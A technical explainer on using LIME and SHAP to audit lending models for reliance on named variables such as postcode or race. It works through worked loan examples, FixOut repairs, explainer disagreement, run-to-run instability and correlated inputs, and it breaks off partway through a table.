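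Under the credit officers' standard, postcode should matter less than payment history. For the first applicant, postcode matters more in every row of the table. For the second, who has a low income, SHAP scores postcode at 0.125 and payment history at 0.100. LIME at its default kernel width also ranks postcode higher, at 0.285 compared with 0.200. With a very narrow kernel, however, LIME gives both features 0.2, because changing either one would lower her score by the same amount.

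## How do scores for single predictions become a verdict on a named variable?

LIME and SHAP score the features of one application at a time, but the credit officers' standard applies to the lender's model as a whole. An auditor therefore has to score many applications, combine the scores into one number per feature and compare that number with a limit. The verdict can depend on how the auditor combines the scores and which limit they use.

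### Ways to combine the scores

The usual summary of SHAP values is the mean absolute value. The auditor drops the minus signs and averages over n cases:

mean |φᵢ| = (1/n) × Σ |φᵢ(x)|

In the loan model, postcode's SHAP value is 0.175 or −0.175 for applicants with a high income, and 0.125 or −0.125 for those with a low income. The sign depends on whether the postcode is favourable. The mean absolute value over all eight profiles is 0.15. Other summaries of the same scores look like this:

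| Summary over the eight profiles | I | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the total | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| Profiles in which the feature ranks in the top two | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Mean absolute value, high income only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| Mean absolute value, low income only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Signed mean, favourable postcode only | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

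The signed mean cannot measure reliance over the whole dataset, because positive and negative values cancel. SHAP values are departures from an average, so if the features are independent and the auditor explains the same cases that serve as background data, every signed mean is zero, whatever the model. Signed means are more useful for comparing groups. The SHAP values for postcode average 0.15 among applicants with a favourable postcode and −0.15 among the rest, and the difference of 0.30 equals the gap between the two groups' average scores.

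A feature's share of the total is easy to read, but it depends on the other features. If the lender added another influential feature, postcode's share would fall even if its effect stayed the same. Counting how often a feature ranks in the top k discards the size of the scores, and the result depends on k. In the loan model, k = 2 separates postcode from payment history, but k = 3 includes every feature for every applicant.

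Charts conventionally list features from largest to smallest absolute score, as *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) explains. *φ-Table* (2025) objects that such rankings omit the direction, uncertainty and stability of each effect.

Postcode ranks above payment history in every whole-dataset summary that separates the two, and LIME with equal weights gives the same order. The model therefore fails the credit officers' standard on these figures, because postcode should rank below payment history. The test needs no arbitrary cut-off because the standard compares one feature with another.

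### What an average can hide

Mean absolute SHAP values are low for rare characteristics. Suppose a share p of applicants have a characteristic that changes the score by d, whatever their other features. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 2p(1 − p)d. With d = 0.3, this is 0.15 if half of the applicants have the characteristic but only about 0.012 if 2% have it. Payment history, which changes the score by 0.2 and is bad for half of the applicants, would have a value of 0.10 and rank far above the rare characteristic. Yet the rare characteristic lowers an applicant's score by more than a bad payment history does. LIME doesn't have this problem, because its coefficient compares having the characteristic with not having it and is 0.3 whether half of the applicants have it or 2% do.

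A model can also rely on a common feature for only a small group of people. For example, another lender's model might use three features: payment history, self-employment and postcode. It adds 0.2 for a good payment history and, only if the applicant is self-employed, 0.6 for a favourable postcode. Half of all applicants have a favourable postcode and 2% are self-employed. Postcode's SHAP value has an absolute size of 0.153 for the self-employed and 0.003 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value across all applicants is 0.006. Averaging over the self-employed alone would show the model's reliance on postcode.

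In this case LIME does worse. At its default settings, it gives postcode a score of about 0.016 even for a self-employed applicant whose postcode contributes 0.6. LIME samples employment status at the frequencies found in the training data, so nearly all of its altered applications describe people for whom postcode has no effect. The individual scores therefore miss postcode's effect on self-employed applicants, and no summary of those scores could recover it.

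An auditor who doesn't know which subgroup to examine can group cases by their SHAP values and average within each group. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) applied a clustering algorithm to simulated data and found two subgroups within a single predicted class. In one, the first feature pushed the prediction up and the second pushed it down. In the other, these effects were reversed, so averaging the signed SHAP values over the whole class would have partly cancelled them out.

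When LIME keeps only K features per case, a feature's average share of the weight also depends on which explanations are counted. If postcode appears in 4 of 100 explanations and accounts for half the weight in each, its average share is 2% over all 100 and 50% over the four. *NormLime* (2019) proposes a global score built from the explanations that include a feature. This makes rare but strong reliance visible but hides how rare it is, so an auditor should report both averages.

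Even a mean absolute SHAP value of zero does not prove that a model ignores a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model of two features whose values in the data all lie on a ring. The output varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This happens because SHAP mixes values from different cases and so evaluates the model at points off the ring, where the outputs were designed to cancel the real effect.

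Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values, so that the explained cases include the unrealistic combinations too. They proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at all such combinations, the model does not depend on it there. They also proved that if KernelSHAP gives a small average on the shuffled data, removing the feature would change the predictions little. The features in the loan data are already independent, so shuffling would make no difference.

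### SP-LIME picks cases for a person to read

Instead of averaging, an auditor can read a few well-chosen explanations in full. Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME (submodular pick) to choose them. It starts from a table W with one row per case and one column per feature, where Wᵢⱼ is the absolute LIME weight of feature j in case i. For text, the global importance of word j is

Gⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

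The coverage of a set of cases V is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Gⱼ × 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some case i in V]

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the set of at most B cases with the highest coverage, where B is the number of explanations a person is willing to read. Checking every set would take too long, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the case that raises coverage most. This always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

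The method favours variety. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.4 in all of 100 messages and another has a weight of 0.6 in only two. Their weights sum to 40 and 1.2, a ratio of 33 to 1, but taking square roots reduces the ratio to about 6 to 1. Once a chosen message contains the common word, further messages earn no more credit for that word, so one of the two with the rare word becomes a better choice.

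Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME's selection of messages by asking people to choose between two text classifiers: the classifier that had learned misleading words from message headers, and one trained on a cleaned version of the same messages. The cleaned classifier was right less often on the original test messages (88.6% against 94.0%) but more often on new web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Each condition had 100 people, and each person saw six messages with six highlighted words in each. People picked the better classifier much more often when SP-LIME chose the messages than when the messages were chosen at random. In a separate simulation, SP-LIME's advantage over random selection was largest when the simulated user saw only a few cases.

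The coverage formula counts any weight above zero as full coverage, which is a drawback when auditing a named variable. If the auditor makes LIME score every feature so that it cannot drop the named variable, one case may cover every feature, and the choice of the remaining cases becomes arbitrary. The selection is also deliberately unrepresentative, so an average over the chosen cases does not estimate the average over all applicants.

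### LimeOut and FixOut turn a ranking into a verdict

*LimeOut* (Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli, 2020) introduced a fairness test built on SP-LIME. The program combines the LIME scores of the cases SP-LIME selects into a list of the ten most important features. If the list includes sensitive features, the program classifies the model as unfair and builds a replacement model. *FixOut* introduced a successor that works with any explainer that scores features, including SHAP.

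FixOut works as follows:

1. The user supplies a trained model, its training data, a list of sensitive features and an explainer.
2. The program explains a sample of cases, chosen at random or by submodular pick, and combines the scores for each feature.
3. It lists the k features with the largest combined scores, ignoring their signs.
4. It flags the model if at least one sensitive feature is on the list.
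5. If it flags the model, it trains one new version without each listed sensitive feature, and another without any of them.
6. The repaired model outputs the average of the new versions' probabilities, which can be a weighted average.

The combined scores in Alves and colleagues' experiments appear to be signed totals, since they grow roughly in proportion to the number of cases explained. Positive and negative scores can cancel in such totals. For the eight loan profiles, every total would be zero, so the list would have no meaningful order.

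The rule has also changed between versions. In the original experiments, LimeOut took no action on a credit model with only one sensitive feature in its top ten. In *Making ML models fairer through explanations*, Alves, Bhargava and colleagues (2020) explicitly required two sensitive features for a model to fail. They then tested four models that predict whether a US mortgage is high-priced, treating sex, race and ethnicity as sensitive. None failed at k = 10, so they raised k to 15, and three failed. In one of these, ethnicity ranked ninth and race twelfth, so FixOut's rule, which requires only one sensitive feature, would have flagged it at k = 10.

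Two indicators of whether an applicant was over 62 ranked eighth and tenth in the same model. US lending law restricts the use of age, but the researchers had not listed it as sensitive. If they had, the model would have failed their rule at k = 10. The verdict therefore depended on the length of the list, the number of sensitive features required and which features counted as sensitive, even though the scores did not change.

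### How much does a place in the top ten mean?

A top-ten rule is easy to fail when the model has few features. Alves and colleagues ran FixOut's test 50 times for each combination of explainer, sampling method and sample size on three datasets, each with three sensitive features. The German data describe credit applicants, the Adult data come from the US census and the LSAC data describe law students. If the features were in random order, the chance of at least one sensitive feature in the top ten would follow from simple counting:

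| Dataset | Features | Chance of a flag under random order | Actual flags in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 89% | 38 to 50 |
| Adult | 14 | 99% | 45 to 50 |
| LSAC | 11 | 100% | 50 |

In the law student dataset, only one feature can fall outside the top ten, so the rule must flag every possible model, including one that ignores all three sensitive features. For the other two datasets, a random ranking would be flagged in about 45 and 49 of 50 runs. We can therefore learn almost nothing about these models from the verdict "unfair" at k = 10. In the Adult experiments with SHAP, race often ranked in the top ten even though its average contribution rounded to zero.

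Alves and colleagues proposed an algorithm, FIND-K, to choose k. The algorithm uses kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

γ = (1/n) × Σ ((xᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴

Here μ is the mean of the n contributions and σ is their standard deviation. FIND-K removes features one at a time from the bottom of the list and stops when the kurtosis differs from that of the full list by more than a threshold α. The loan model's mean absolute SHAP values, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, have a kurtosis of 1.5. Removing payment history, which has the lowest value, changes the kurtosis by 0.5, to 1.0. With α = 0.4, the algorithm would stop there, keep income and postcode, and so flag the model.

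The user now has to choose α instead of k, and the choice matters just as much. For a logistic regression on the German data, explained by LIME with random sampling, FIND-K kept 9.9 features on average at α = 0.5, and FixOut flagged the model in 47 of 50 runs. At α = 3, FIND-K kept 2.6 features and FixOut flagged the model in 8 runs. Alves and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1, partly because these produce lists about as long as those in earlier studies. But kurtosis only describes the shape of the list and has no connection to how much reliance on sex or race a law or a lender should tolerate.

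The number of explained cases affects the verdict too. With LIME and random sampling on the German data, FixOut flagged models in 38 of 50 runs when it explained 1% of the cases and in all 50 when it explained 10%. Retraining the model can also change the rankings.

A limit on a variable's influence is easier to defend if it means something apart from the variable's place in a ranked list of features. The limit could compare the variable with a specified feature, as the credit officers' standard does, or set a maximum effect in percentage points. Rank is irrelevant for a variable that the law bans outright.

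### What the repair does to the scores

Alves and colleagues illustrate the repair with a random forest trained on the German data and explained by SHAP. The dataset combines sex and marital status in a single feature. After the repair, this feature dropped from first place (with a contribution of −10.76) to seventh (−3.31), and its share of the top ten features' total fell from 15% to 6%.

The repaired model would still fail the same test with k = 10, because seventh place is inside the top ten. The researchers also treat whether the applicant has a registered telephone as sensitive, and that variable stayed in tenth place.

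The sex and marital status feature survives the repair because FixOut averages several models, one of which still uses it. The original top ten contained two sensitive features, so FixOut trained three new versions: one without sex and marital status, one without the telephone feature and one without either. The version without only the telephone feature makes up a third of the average. Averaging the models also averages their SHAP values, so if that version relies on sex and marital status as much as the original did, the new contribution should be about a third of 10.76, or 3.59, which is close to the reported 3.31.

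With n listed features, n − 1 of the n + 1 new versions still use each feature. The remaining reliance on each is therefore about a third of the original for two listed features and about half for three. If only one feature is listed, none of the new versions use it.

Removing every sensitive feature would end the model's direct use of them, but it can lower accuracy. For Bhargava and colleagues' logistic regression on the German data, accuracy fell from 74.67% to 69% without the three sensitive features, while the averaged model stayed at 74.67%. On the Adult data, the averaged model reached 84.18%, up from 82.65% for the original. The averaged model is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to reduce reliance on a sensitive variable, but it would not satisfy a standard that bans the variable, because it still takes the variable as an input.

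The main evidence that the repair works comes from the same explainer that was used to find the problem. If LIME misses a kind of reliance in the original model, as it does for the self-employed applicants, it will probably miss it in the repaired one too. Alves, Bhargava and colleagues responded to similar concerns by also measuring outcomes, such as gaps in approval rates. On the German data, most of these measures improved, but not for the feature that records foreign workers. On the Adult data, they mostly stayed the same. These measures don't depend on LIME, but they track results rather than reliance. Counting how many of the new versions use a feature, or changing the feature and checking how the output changes, would test reliance more directly.

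Alves and colleagues also tried FixOut on a classifier that labels tweets as offensive or not. They took all 4,163 inoffensive tweets from an existing dataset and an equal number of offensive ones. Each word is a feature, and FixOut drops a word by deleting it from every tweet. The sensitive words were mostly racial slurs and their spelling variants, along with "black" and "white".

The repair worked well with three words. In a random forest explained by SHAP, the word ranked seventh fell to 55th, and its contribution dropped from 0.276 to 0.021. The repair was less effective with seven words, as expected, because six of the eight new versions still used each word. The researchers therefore divided the words into three groups and dropped one whole group at a time. This required only four versions, two of which ignored any given word. LIME's scores for the chosen words often fell by nearly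 half, as expected from averaging those four versions.

LIME and SHAP gave different results for one slur after the repair. With LIME, the word became less important by both score and rank. With SHAP, its score fell but its rank rose, because the scores of other words fell further. The SHAP results would therefore count as increased reliance on this word if judged by rank, but as reduced reliance if judged by score.

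### Testing for a variable that is not an input

All of these summaries need a score for the named variable. If a lender leaves race out of its model, race gets no score, but the model may still treat racial groups differently through a proxy such as postcode.

Even when the protected variable is an input, its score can mislead. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes that a mean absolute SHAP value well away from zero for the protected variable indicates a violation of demographic parity. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) show that a value of zero does not rule out a violation. In their counterexample, a feature X takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected variable Z is X². The model uses only X, so Z has a SHAP value of zero. But if a lender approved everyone with X of at least 2, it would approve half of the people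 with Z = 4 and nobody with Z = 1.

Mougan and colleagues instead test whether the SHAP values of the other features reveal who belongs to which group. They call the condition "equal treatment" and define it as statistical independence between the full set of SHAP values and Z. The auditor needs to know each person's group, even if the model does not. The test has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data, or take an existing model.
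2. Compute SHAP values for a second part, leaving out any score for Z itself.
3. Train a classifier, the "inspector", to predict Z from those SHAP values.
4. Measure how well the inspector separates the groups on a third part.

The measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the inspector gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, the AUC is not inflated when one group is much larger. A statistical test then checks whether the AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

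Suppose the loan applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B, and 80% of A but only 20% of B have a favourable postcode. Income and payment history don't differ between the groups. The inspector can tell from the sign of postcode's SHAP value which kind of postcode an applicant has, and can use that to guess the group. If we pair each applicant in A with each in B, the sign orders 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pairs correctly and ties on 0.32. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

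Equal treatment is a stricter condition than demographic parity. SHAP values and the base value add up to the prediction, so if the SHAP values are independent of Z, the predictions are too. But predictions can be independent of Z even when the SHAP values are not, because differences in separate features can cancel. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, with no visible effect on the distribution of predictions.

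Mougan and colleagues found such cases in US census data from California. For a model predicting long commutes, an inspector trained only on the predictions could not distinguish Asian from Black people (AUC 0.502), while one trained on the SHAP values reached an AUC of 0.677. For a model predicting income, the AUC was 0.62 for White and Black people and 0.501 for groups assigned at random. In simulations, the AUC rose with the correlation between Z and a feature if the model used that feature. If the model did not use it, the AUC stayed near 0.5, but an inspector trained on the raw inputs gave a false positive.

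They also ran the simulations with LIME in place of SHAP. The AUCs were similar whether or not the model used the proxy, but the LIME results were less stable. LIME was also much slower than TreeSHAP, and the gap widened with more cases and more features. The test requires scores for every feature of every case, so TreeSHAP suits it better than LIME, which fits a new surrogate for each case.

The result also depends on the inspector. For one census model, the AUC ranged from 0.634 with a decision tree to 0.821 with logistic regression. But logistic regression, which the main experiments used, can miss differences that a decision tree would find. One example is the lender that judges applicants with a favourable postcode by income and the rest by payment history. Income's SHAP values have a magnitude of 0.375 for applicants with a favourable postcode and 0.125 for the others, and the magnitudes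 for payment history are reversed. A decision tree could use these values to separate the groups perfectly. However, the values are positive and negative equally often in both groups, so any weighted sum of them gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. An auditor should therefore try several inspectors before accepting a result near 0.5.

Ferrara writes that an AUC better than chance proves that the model treats the groups differently, which is true only under the paper's definition of treatment. If one group has higher incomes and the model uses only income, the SHAP values will differ between the groups even though the model applies the same rule to everybody. Whether that is a fault depends on whether income is an acceptable criterion, which the AUC doesn't measure.

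The AUC also doesn't measure how much the model relies on a proxy. If the lender made both postcode terms in the loan model a hundred times smaller, the auditor could still tell the postcode from the sign of its SHAP value, and the AUC would still be 0.80. To measure the size of the effect, the auditor can compare the groups' average SHAP values, an approach that Mougan and colleagues trace to a 2020 workshop paper by Lundberg. In the original loan model, postcode's SHAP value averages 0.09 in group A and −0.09 in group B. The difference of 0.18 is the whole gap between the groups' average scores. In the weakened model, the difference would be 0.0018. Averages can miss differences that cancel out, as they do for the lender with two tests, but they are in percentage points of the model's output, so the auditor can compare them with a limit.

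## Do LIME and SHAP agree with each other, and with themselves?

Auditors often run one method a single time before reporting that postcode matters more than payment history. The loan model is small enough to work out exactly, and LIME with default settings ranks its features in the same order as SHAP. On larger models, the two methods often disagree, and either can give a different result when rerun.

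### How to compare two sets of scores

The lender that adds 0.6 for a favourable postcode, but only for the self-employed, provides an example of disagreement. If half of its applicants have a good payment history, a self-employed applicant with a good payment history and a favourable postcode gets these scores:

| Feature | SHAP | LIME, default width | Share of SHAP total | Share of LIME total |
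|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 0.441 | 0.344 | 64% | 61% |
| Postcode | 0.153 | 0.016 | 22% | 3% |
| Payment history | 0.100 | 0.200 | 14% | 36% |

The raw LIME and SHAP scores are not directly comparable because the two methods use different baselines. Payment history adds 0.2 for everyone, yet LIME scores it at 0.200 and SHAP at 0.100. Dividing each absolute score by the sum of the absolute scores gives its normalised magnitude, or share of the total. The shares are on a common scale, although they still describe different contrasts. In this example, they show a real disagreement between the methods about postcode.

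Other measures use only the order and sign of the scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined six of them in the first systematic study of such conflicts. Four compare the k features with the largest absolute scores:

| Measure | Share of the top k features that have | Value for k = 2 | Value for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | a place in both lists | 0.50 | 1.00 |
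| Rank agreement | the same position in both lists | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | a place in both lists and the same sign | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same position and the same sign | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The other two apply to any set of features that the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, here two out of three. Rank correlation, also known as Spearman's ρ, is

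ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For this applicant it is 0.5.

The credit officers' standard concerns only postcode and payment history, and the two methods rank these in opposite orders, so the applicant's scores fail the standard under SHAP but pass it under LIME. SHAP's order is correct here, since switching her postcode would lower the model's output by 0.6 and switching her payment history would lower it by only 0.2.

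### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one said the raw values from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead for differences in the top features (21 people), in the signs (19) or in the order of the top features (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, for example whether salary matters more than credit score in a loan decision.

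The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes with each input. Agreement varied with the type of data. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features, which were whole regions of the image. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven.

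Sampling error explains little of this disagreement. For COMPAS, the researchers evaluated all 128 coalitions, so the SHAP values are exact, and they increased LIME's sample until further samples made little difference. If anything, some of the measures understate the disagreement, because two random lists of the top five out of seven features share 71% of their entries on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 on COMPAS would therefore be no better than chance.

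In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of conflicting or partly conflicting explanations. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Intuition is a poor guide for an audit, because an auditor who keeps the explanation that looks right is likely to miss a reliance they didn't expect. Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring which explanation fits the model better.

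Later work has explained the disagreements better than it has resolved them. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a simple formula to the model over some set of altered inputs. They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well a formula fits over one set, its largest error on some other set is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any formula of that type could achieve over all inputs. For example, LIME's postcode coefficient of 0.016 fits the model well for altered applications drawn from the general population but badly for those of self-employed people.

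Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes no sense. That holds if the user has not said which comparison matters. An auditor can define the comparison by specifying the applicants, the alternative postcodes and the features that stay fixed, and can then reject a score based on a different comparison.

Measures of faithfulness, or how well an explanation fits the model, can also disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such measures for tabular data because the number of options leaves users unsure how to proceed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper, shows that different definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

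### Scores change when the explainer runs again

LIME generates new random samples each time it runs, so its coefficients change even if the model and the applicant stay the same. In *S-LIME* (2021), repeated runs on one case in a breast cancer dataset selected different features and ranked even the top three in different orders. The Lasso makes this worse because a small change in the samples can determine whether a feature gets a score at all. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that LIME's tabular software adds more randomness when it picks a value inside each bin.

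KernelSHAP's scores also vary between runs, because it samples coalitions and, often, background rows. TreeSHAP doesn't sample coalitions, and in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), ten runs on the same input gave identical scores. Its scores can still change if the user draws new background rows for each run.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP scores vary between runs on four datasets, using 100 background rows per run. Their largest effects came from a neural network trained on part of a dataset of 45,000 credit records. The most important feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs for the same applicant, but the overall distance between the two sets of scores stayed below the benchmark they calculated from random scores. Tiny changes can reorder features that have similar scores.

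Explanations were sometimes unstable even when the model's predictions were confident. Replacing the background rows with a few cluster averages made the scores much steadier, but moved many of them further from those calculated with the full training data. Consistent scores can therefore still be inaccurate. Similarly, fixing the random seed, which determines the random draws, makes a report reproducible but no more accurate.

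Taking more samples does reduce the error. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number needed to confirm that feature i outranks feature j:

n = (z / (φᵢ − φⱼ))² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

Here σ² is the variance of a single sampled contribution, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. Suppose an auditor estimates the loan model's SHAP values by drawing a random order of features and a random background applicant for each sample. For the first applicant, postcode leads payment history by 0.075, and the formula gives about 31 samples per feature. For the second, the lead is 0.025, and the formula gives about 181.

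Close scores are common. Goldwasser and Hooker tested SHAP on 30 cases from the German credit data, and at the 5% significance level they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of them. They propose that the software keep sampling until it can confirm the ranking, or report that it has failed.

### Measuring a noise floor

An auditor can measure this variation by running the explainer several times on the same case with different seeds. The typical difference between two runs is the noise floor. If two reports differ by less than this, the difference is not evidence that anything has changed.

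Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used a noise floor to test how grouping ages into bins, a routine step in data preparation, affects LIME and SHAP explanations. The model was a random forest of 200 trees that predicts whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Patel froze the trained model and explained its predictions for the same 120 people with their original ages and with binned ages.

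The main experiment grouped ages into three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal-width bins, for example, every age under 41.3 became 29.2. KernelSHAP ran three times per person and LIME five times. Together with two further checks on the choice of midpoint, these runs produced 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations.

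On unchanged data, LIME's normalised score for age varied about five times as much between runs as SHAP's. The next table gives the median change in the age score after binning as a multiple of each method's own noise floor, along with the share of people whose predicted class changed:

| Age bins | SHAP change ÷ noise floor | LIME change ÷ noise floor | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
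| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

SHAP's age score moved beyond its noise floor in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in two. The second of those two LIME results is marginal, because it falls just below the floor if the scores are normalised.

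A ratio below 1 means that binning changed LIME's output less than a user would see it change between two ordinary runs. Binning could still have affected LIME, because Patel used different random draws to measure the floor but the same draws for the original and binned versions, which cancels much of the noise.

The median is also too low a threshold for a single applicant, because half of all differences caused by chance exceed it. Patel defined a large change as one beyond the 95th percentile of the differences between runs. By that test, 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bins, had a large change in SHAP's age score while their predicted class stayed the same. The model's AUC, its ability to rank high earners above low earners, fell by at most 0.004, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change in the explanations.

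Binning hardly changed the rankings. The median rank correlation between the original and binned versions was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features typically stayed the same. But a correlation over twelve features can hide a change in the rank of one particular variable. Swapping two neighbouring features lowers it only to 0.993, even if the swap reverses the credit officers' verdict. With three equal-width bins, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME.

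### Binning also changes the model's input

Patel shows why the experiment can't establish that SHAP is fragile and LIME robust. The trained forest stays the same, but it now receives 29.2 instead of a person's real age, so its output may legitimately change.

For KernelSHAP the equivalence is exact. The method builds each altered case by combining some of the person's values with some from a background row. Binning the ages before or after this step gives the same case. If q is the binning step, x the person and B the background data, then

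KernelSHAP(f with binning, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

The new SHAP values are the same as those the original model would give for a person aged 29.2, compared with background people whose ages have also been binned. LIME has no such equivalence, because it draws unbinned ages and fits a straight line through outputs that now change in steps.

Patel gives three possible reasons for LIME's smaller response. SHAP has to distribute any change in the prediction among the features, while LIME can absorb some of it in the surrogate's constant term. LIME's straight line may also smooth out the steps, or its noise may hide an effect of similar size. The first reason would fit the finding that changes in SHAP's age score tracked changes in the prediction (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76), while changes in LIME's barely did. The experiment cannot distinguish between these reasons, and it covers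 only one feature, one dataset and one type of model.

Patel turned off LIME's own binning of numerical features for the main experiment because it would have binned the original ages too. The surrogate's median R², a measure of its fit, stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, so it barely reflected the changes in the age score.

Patel built on *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, a 2025 study that found larger effects from ordinary data preparation. The study used Virginia census data and treated age and race as protected features. In one example, binning age without changing the model moved age from first to fifth in the SHAP ranking. When the researchers trained a new model for each set of bins, age moved by as many as 20 places.

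The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. The 2025 researchers split each categorical feature into several yes/no columns, which creates more places to move between. The 20-place change was also the largest, rather than a typical one. Training a new model also mixes the effects of binning and retraining. In his own smaller test, Patel found that binning and retraining together changed SHAP's age score about twice as much as binning alone.

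The 2025 study also shows how a lender could exploit data preparation. The researchers searched for age bins that made age look unimportant without retraining the model. On one task, merging White and Black people into a single category brought the score for race close to zero. Patel's equation shows why SHAP's arithmetic would not expose this. The scores correctly describe how the model treats the altered inputs, but the lender makes its decisions on the original ones.

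Auditors therefore need the inputs the model receives in use, and the code that prepares them. Comparing explanations with real decisions can help. When age was grouped into two bins on the income task, about 11% of the explanations added up to a different outcome from the model's original prediction. Merging racial categories was harder to detect because it produced a mismatch in 2% of explanations or fewer.

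### What agreement can show

LIME and KernelSHAP are too similar for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) points out that they differ mainly in how they weight the altered cases. Both also usually ignore correlations between inputs when they fill in values. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that, in general, methods that work differently but give similar results are probably about equally faithful or unfaithful to the model.

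LIME and SHAP can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If the lender's background data contain only applicants with favourable postcodes, postcode's SHAP value is zero, even though the model adds 0.2 or 0.4 for a favourable postcode. LIME also gives postcode zero, because it draws its altered applications from the same data. Both results are the same on every run, so the noise floor for postcode is zero too.

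Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this that lets them adjust how much the methods agree. After such training, agreement partly reflects the developer's choice.

If LIME and SHAP both rank postcode above payment history by more than their noise floors, the order is unlikely to be an accident of LIME's kernel or SHAP's baseline. Disagreement can be more useful than agreement, because it may point to an interaction or a small group that one method barely samples. For example, if postcode's share was 22% with SHAP but 3% with LIME, an auditor could resubmit the self-employed applicant's form with a different postcode and see the score drop by 0.6.

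## What do the scores mean when inputs are correlated?

The loan model's three features are independent in the lender's data. In most real data, characteristics such as postcode, income and race are correlated. Two common ways of filling in absent features in SHAP can then give different scores for the same model, applicant and background data.

### Two ways to treat a feature as absent

Marginal removal ignores the correlations between the absent features and the ones that are kept. It draws the features outside the coalition S from the whole of the background data:

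v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional removal respects those correlations. It draws the absent features only from people who share the applicant's values for the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose the auditor keeps an applicant's postcode and removes her income. Marginal removal averages over the incomes of all applicants, while conditional removal averages over the incomes of people with her postcode. Many researchers call the two methods interventional and observational.

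Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but KernelSHAP assumes that inputs are independent, so its ordinary scores are marginal. Sarpong and Commey point out that the choice between conditional and marginal scores often matters more than any other in Shapley-based attribution.

The smallest example of the difference comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model has two yes/no features and outputs the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and half of the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average outputs for the case (1, 1) are:

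| Features kept | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
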